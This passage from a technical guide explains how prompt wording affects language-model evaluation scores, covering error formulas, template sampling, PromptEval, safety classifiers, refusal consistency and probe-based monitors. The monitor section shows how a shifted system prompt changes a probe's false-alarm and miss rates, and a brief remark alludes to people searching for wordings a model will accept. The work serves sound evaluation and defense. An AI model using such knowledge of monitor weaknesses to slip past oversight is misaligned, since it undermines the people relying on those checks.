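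Human readers should confirm that the rewrites preserve the question. The researcher should choose the layers using a separate set of questions, as in the protocol for comparing templates. The baseline to beat should be the margin alone. Some tests should let the model write its answer.

For typos, the missing experiment is to subtract the features that appear only in the misspelt version of a prompt from the hidden state, then let the model continue. If those features cause the errors, subtracting them should restore some correct answers, and more than subtracting an equally long combination of features that both versions share.

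## What a score from a few prompts can support

A score from one prompt template shows how well a model does with that template. To say anything about other templates, a tester also has to know how much the score varies between them. Scores also vary between test questions, so testers use many questions and report a margin of error. The same statistics apply to templates, but the number of templates needed depends on the claim. One template can be enough for a claim about a product that always uses it.

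### Templates as a sample

Suppose a tester draws $T$ templates and $N$ questions at random from everything the model might meet, and runs every question under every template. The expected squared error of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TN}.$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between templates, and $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance due to some questions being harder than others. The remainder, $\sigma_R^2$, covers templates that help on some questions and hurt on others, plus any randomness in the model's output. Adding questions reduces the last two terms but not the template term.

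Suppose a model has an average accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between templates. The variance of a single right-or-wrong mark is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, of which templates contribute $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Suppose also that differences between questions contribute 0.15, leaving 0.0575 from other sources. The table shows the typical error for four designs.

| Design | Answers needed | Typical error |
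|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 template, 12,000 questions | 12,000 | 5.0 points |
| 12 templates, each with the same 1,000 questions | 12,000 | 1.9 points |
| 12 templates, with 1,000 questions divided among them | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

With one template, the error stays at about 5 points however many questions the tester adds. With 12 templates, the template error falls to $5/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.4$ points, about the same as the error from 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy. Dividing the questions among the templates takes no more runs than testing one template and is almost as accurate as the full design. But each template then gets only about 83 questions, too few to measure the differences between templates or to show which answers change.

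The tester must also estimate $\sigma_T$, and a few templates give a poor estimate. If scores on three templates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the usual 95% interval for the true value runs from 2.6 to 31 points. With 12 templates and the same standard deviation, it runs from 3.5 to 8.5 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the calculation to other choices, such as which language model judges the answers. Margins of error that ignore these choices become more misleading as the number of questions grows. In the example, the usual 95% margin for one template and 12,000 questions is 0.8 points, but the typical error is 5 points. In Messing's safety and political-ideology ratings, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

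### Rankings that change with the instruction

The argument for testing with many prompts goes back to *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024). For 25 of the 39 tasks, they used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the instructions and removed faulty versions by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. The other 14 tasks had 7 to 12 human-written versions each. The study covered 20 models and about 6.5 million test instances. Sixteen models were open and instruction-tuned, and eight of those had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. The other four were OpenAI models, which the study tested on a smaller scale.

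Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every instruction and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on 10 simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. The prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the answer format, which may have made the rankings more consistent.

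Changing one word of an instruction, from "excludes" to "lacks", lowered the average accuracy of the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 by 28 points and raised the 3-billion-parameter version's by 46. On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another. Those two instructions were the pair whose rankings agreed least, out of some 15,000 possible pairs, so this example isn't typical.

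Each instruction was tested on only 100 questions. With the remainder assumed above, 175 equally good templates tested on the same 100 questions would have scores with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the highest score would be about 6 points above the average. But a statistical test found significant differences between instructions or models' responses to them on most tasks, so chance doesn't explain the main result. Strict scoring probably explains part of that result. Models based on LLaMA scored below 5% under many instructions, which looks more like answers in the wrong format than a lack of ability.

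The test was significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions. To save money on the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues paired each question with a randomly chosen instruction, much like the last design in the table, and repeated this 20 times.

### Why estimates of the effect of wording differ

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes such as typos, added characters and paraphrases account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. A single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Messing, by contrast, attributes only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to prompts, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt.

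The two percentages measure different things. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual marks. The part they attribute to prompts is the average variance of a question's marks across wordings, much like Sadrieh's measure. In the invented ten-question table used earlier to explain sensitivity measures, this part is 49% of the total variance. Less than 1% of the total comes from some templates being better than others overall, and the other 48% comes from templates that suit some questions and not others.

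Messing instead splits the variance of the average score, where such effects largely cancel out over many questions. The two studies also used different models and prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the part of the variance they attribute to prompts includes any randomness in the output, and they describe it as an upper bound.

### Choosing templates that resemble real use

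The error calculation assumes that the tested templates represent those the model will be given. If a tester writes 12 versions of one sentence, $\sigma_T$ describes only rewrites of that kind. Romanou and colleagues' results for three small models show how much the choice of templates matters. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points, under the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

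| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Special characters around the prompt | Added context | GPT-4o paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only GPT-4o's paraphrases would conclude that Llama 3.1 8B is insensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases may even make questions easier, because language models tend to standardise the text they paraphrase.

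The average should also reflect how often each kind of wording occurs. If typos lower accuracy by 9 points but appear in only a tenth of requests, they lower average accuracy by 0.9 points. Real requests are the best source of wordings. If none are available, a tester can ask several people to write the prompt independently.

Messing requires all versions of a prompt in a sample to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines a sample more broadly. It treats a basic prompt, a step-by-step reasoning prompt and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents as a sample of common strategies, and argues that prompts explain little of the variance. By Messing's rule, these three prompts are separate conditions. Under either definition, three prompts give a very uncertain estimate of the spread.

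Some templates are faulty. Sadrieh removed one that read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and had "other location" as the correct answer. A model that hasn't seen the list of categories has no basis for choosing that label. Keeping such templates would lower every model's worst score and make the models look more sensitive to the prompt than they are.

### How many templates are enough

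A tester needs about $(\sigma_T/e)^2$ templates to reduce the template error of an average to $e$ points. An error of 1 point requires 4 templates if the standard deviation $\sigma_T$ is 2 points and 25 if it is 5. With the standard deviations that Hua and colleagues found for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the same error requires 784 templates under log-probability scoring but only one with a judge. Correcting a faulty scoring method can therefore save more work than any sampling scheme.

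Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how easy the template makes the task, $\theta_i$, and how difficult the question is, $\beta_j$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Suppose template A has an ease of 1 and template B an ease of 0.2. On a question with a difficulty of 0.5, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 62% with A and 43% with B. On an easier question with a difficulty of −1, it is 88% with A and 77% with B.

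The software tests a small selection of template-question pairs, chosen so that each template appears about as often as any other, and likewise each question. It estimates the ease and difficulty values from the results, predicts the marks for the untested pairs, and averages the observed and predicted marks for each template. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, such as line breaks and colons, so that results from one template contribute to the estimates for similar ones.

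On BIG-Bench Hard, 200 answers per task, about 1.15% of all template-question combinations, were usually enough to estimate the median template's accuracy well. Estimating the accuracy of the best and worst templates took more answers. Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that estimating the distribution of accuracy over hundreds of templates takes as much computation as two to four ordinary single-template tests.

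The method covers only the templates in the pool, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative pool. The basic version also assumes that templates rank in the same order on every question. Sadrieh's results often contradict this, so the basic version may estimate each template's average well but can't reliably predict which answers will change.

Claims about a whole benchmark need fewer prompt templates than claims about one part of it. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU. Accuracy averaged over all 57 subjects varied relatively little between templates, but for most models, accuracy on a single subject differed by about 10 points between the best and worst templates.

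Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the error comes from. On MMLU, adding questions reduced the error most at first. Once the test used all 200 available questions, adding prompt versions cut the error to about half that of a single-prompt test. In the safety ratings, three prompts and three judges lowered the standard error by 49% compared with one of each. Using five prompts and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at about 13 times the cost.

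### Average, worst case, ranking or one template

The average score over prompt templates is a reasonable summary for a developer releasing a general model, because it describes the typical result across many users. A particular user may still get worse results than the average by always phrasing requests in a way that works badly.

A worst-case claim needs many more templates. The chance that $T$ random templates include at least one from the worst 5% is $1 - 0.95^T$, which is 46% for 12 templates and reaches 95% only at 59. The lowest observed score is also partly due to bad luck, so the tester should retest the template that produced it on new questions. Even then, an untested template may score lower.

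When two models take the same test, template effects that they share cancel out. If templates affect both with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and the effects have a correlation of $r$, the smallest difference that templates alone would rarely produce is about

$$1.96\,\sigma_T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{T}}.$$

For $\sigma_T = 5$ points and unrelated effects, this is 13.9 points with one template and 4.0 with 12. If the effects have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 6.2 and 1.8. Maia Polo and colleagues found little consistency across models in which templates worked best, so a tester shouldn't count on the effects cancelling out much. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar calculation for tests scored by language models and concludes that adding questions doesn't reduce some parts of the error.

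Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a score for choosing a model that must be both accurate and consistent across prompts. It multiplies the model's accuracy with its best instruction template by 1 minus the gap between that accuracy and its average across templates. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 0.74 with its best template but averaged 0.17, so its combined score is $0.74 \times (1 - 0.57) = 0.32$. A model with a best score of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would get 0.48. A developer who can use the same template every time would still prefer Falcon, because its best score is higher.

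### Small models as fixed components

Many small models do one job inside a larger program, such as sorting customer messages. The program always inserts each message into the same template, so $\sigma_T$ drops out of the calculation and the developer doesn't need to test other templates. A test with that exact template and 1,000 representative messages has a standard error of about 1.4 points at 70% accuracy.

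Customers' messages still vary in typos and phrasing, so the test messages have to come from real use or something close to it. The test also has to match the product exactly, including line breaks, the model version and how the program parses the answer.

Choosing a template by its score on the test messages inflates that score. Suppose a developer tries 50 equally good templates on the same 200 messages. With the remainder assumed earlier, the highest score will exceed that template's true accuracy by almost 4 points on average. Testing the chosen template on new messages removes this inflation.

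A developer who later changes the template needs to test it again on the same messages. If 40 out of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 30 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.8. The drop could easily be chance, but 70 messages now get a different result. When there are no correct answers to compare with, the developer can use the permutation test of Rauba and colleagues to check whether a new prompt or model version has shifted the meaning of the outputs. Running the test on 20 requests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm, so the threshold needs correcting for the number of tests.

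### Safety classifiers and refusals

A safety classifier labels text as safe or unsafe. Its developer controls the template containing the instructions, but not the text to be classified. Testing with one template can therefore be enough, but the test still needs input texts with many different wordings.

Messing's safety ratings come from language models acting as judges, a job much like a classifier's. Three judges rated 141 responses from four large models. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge. But another 12.4% came from the wording affecting the judges differently. A product that uses one judge has no variation between judges, and this interaction makes up more than a fifth of the remaining variance. So the low figure for wording doesn't show that a particular classifier is insensitive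 to its instructions, least of all a small one.

About 94% of the responses were safe, so a classifier that called everything safe would be about 94% accurate. The tester therefore has to report missed unsafe texts and false alarms separately for each wording. Estimating these rates takes more data than estimating overall accuracy. In a set of 1,000 texts with 60 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 10% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

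Some models also change whether they refuse a request when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran requests through Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. A larger Llama model judged whether each response was a refusal. A single run matched the majority of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs did so 95% of the time.

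These figures imply that two runs of the same request would disagree in about 8% to 15% of cases. If a harmless rewording changes 10% of decisions in a test with one run per wording, randomness alone could explain it. A fair test would run each wording several times and count only the changes beyond this baseline. It would also include harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse. Its results would apply only to ordinary rewording, because someone searching for a wording that the model will accept won't choose one at random.

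### Probes as monitors

A probe can also serve as a monitor that scores a model's hidden states and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The truth probes discussed earlier sometimes failed when a statement was negated or followed by a question, so passing a test with one prompt template is weak evidence that a monitor will work with all the templates it has to handle.

A constant shift in scores leaves AUC unchanged but can greatly change a monitor's error rates. Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. If a new system prompt raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%. A shift of one standard deviation raises it to 9.2%, which means 920 false alarms instead of 100 on 10,000 harmless requests a day. A downward shift would make the monitor miss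 more of the cases it should catch.

The developer should therefore keep the probe and threshold fixed, test them under every system prompt in use, and report both error rates for the prompt where they perform worst. A second check on requests that score close to the threshold may catch some of the errors, since Mei and Ma found that these requests were the most likely to be misclassified after a change of wording.

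### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a score, with invented entries for a small model that classifies film reviews.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average accuracy for users who write their own prompts |
| Templates and their source | 12 templates, written independently by 12 people; full text published |
| Questions and repeats | 1,000 reviews, each under all 12 templates; one run, always taking the most probable token |
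| Scoring method | The model writes its answer and software looks for the label; 2% of outputs had no readable label and counted as wrong |
| Average and error | 70%, with a standard error of 1.9 points that includes both templates and questions |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 5 points; lowest template 61%, highest 78% |
| Item flips | 62% of reviews had the same mark under all templates; 38% changed at least once |
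| Overlap with training | Four templates also appeared in the fine-tuning data; accuracy was 74% on these and 68% on the other eight |

In this example, the claim concerns prompts that users write themselves, so the 68% from the eight unfamiliar templates is a better estimate than the overall 70%. Its standard error has to be recalculated for eight templates.
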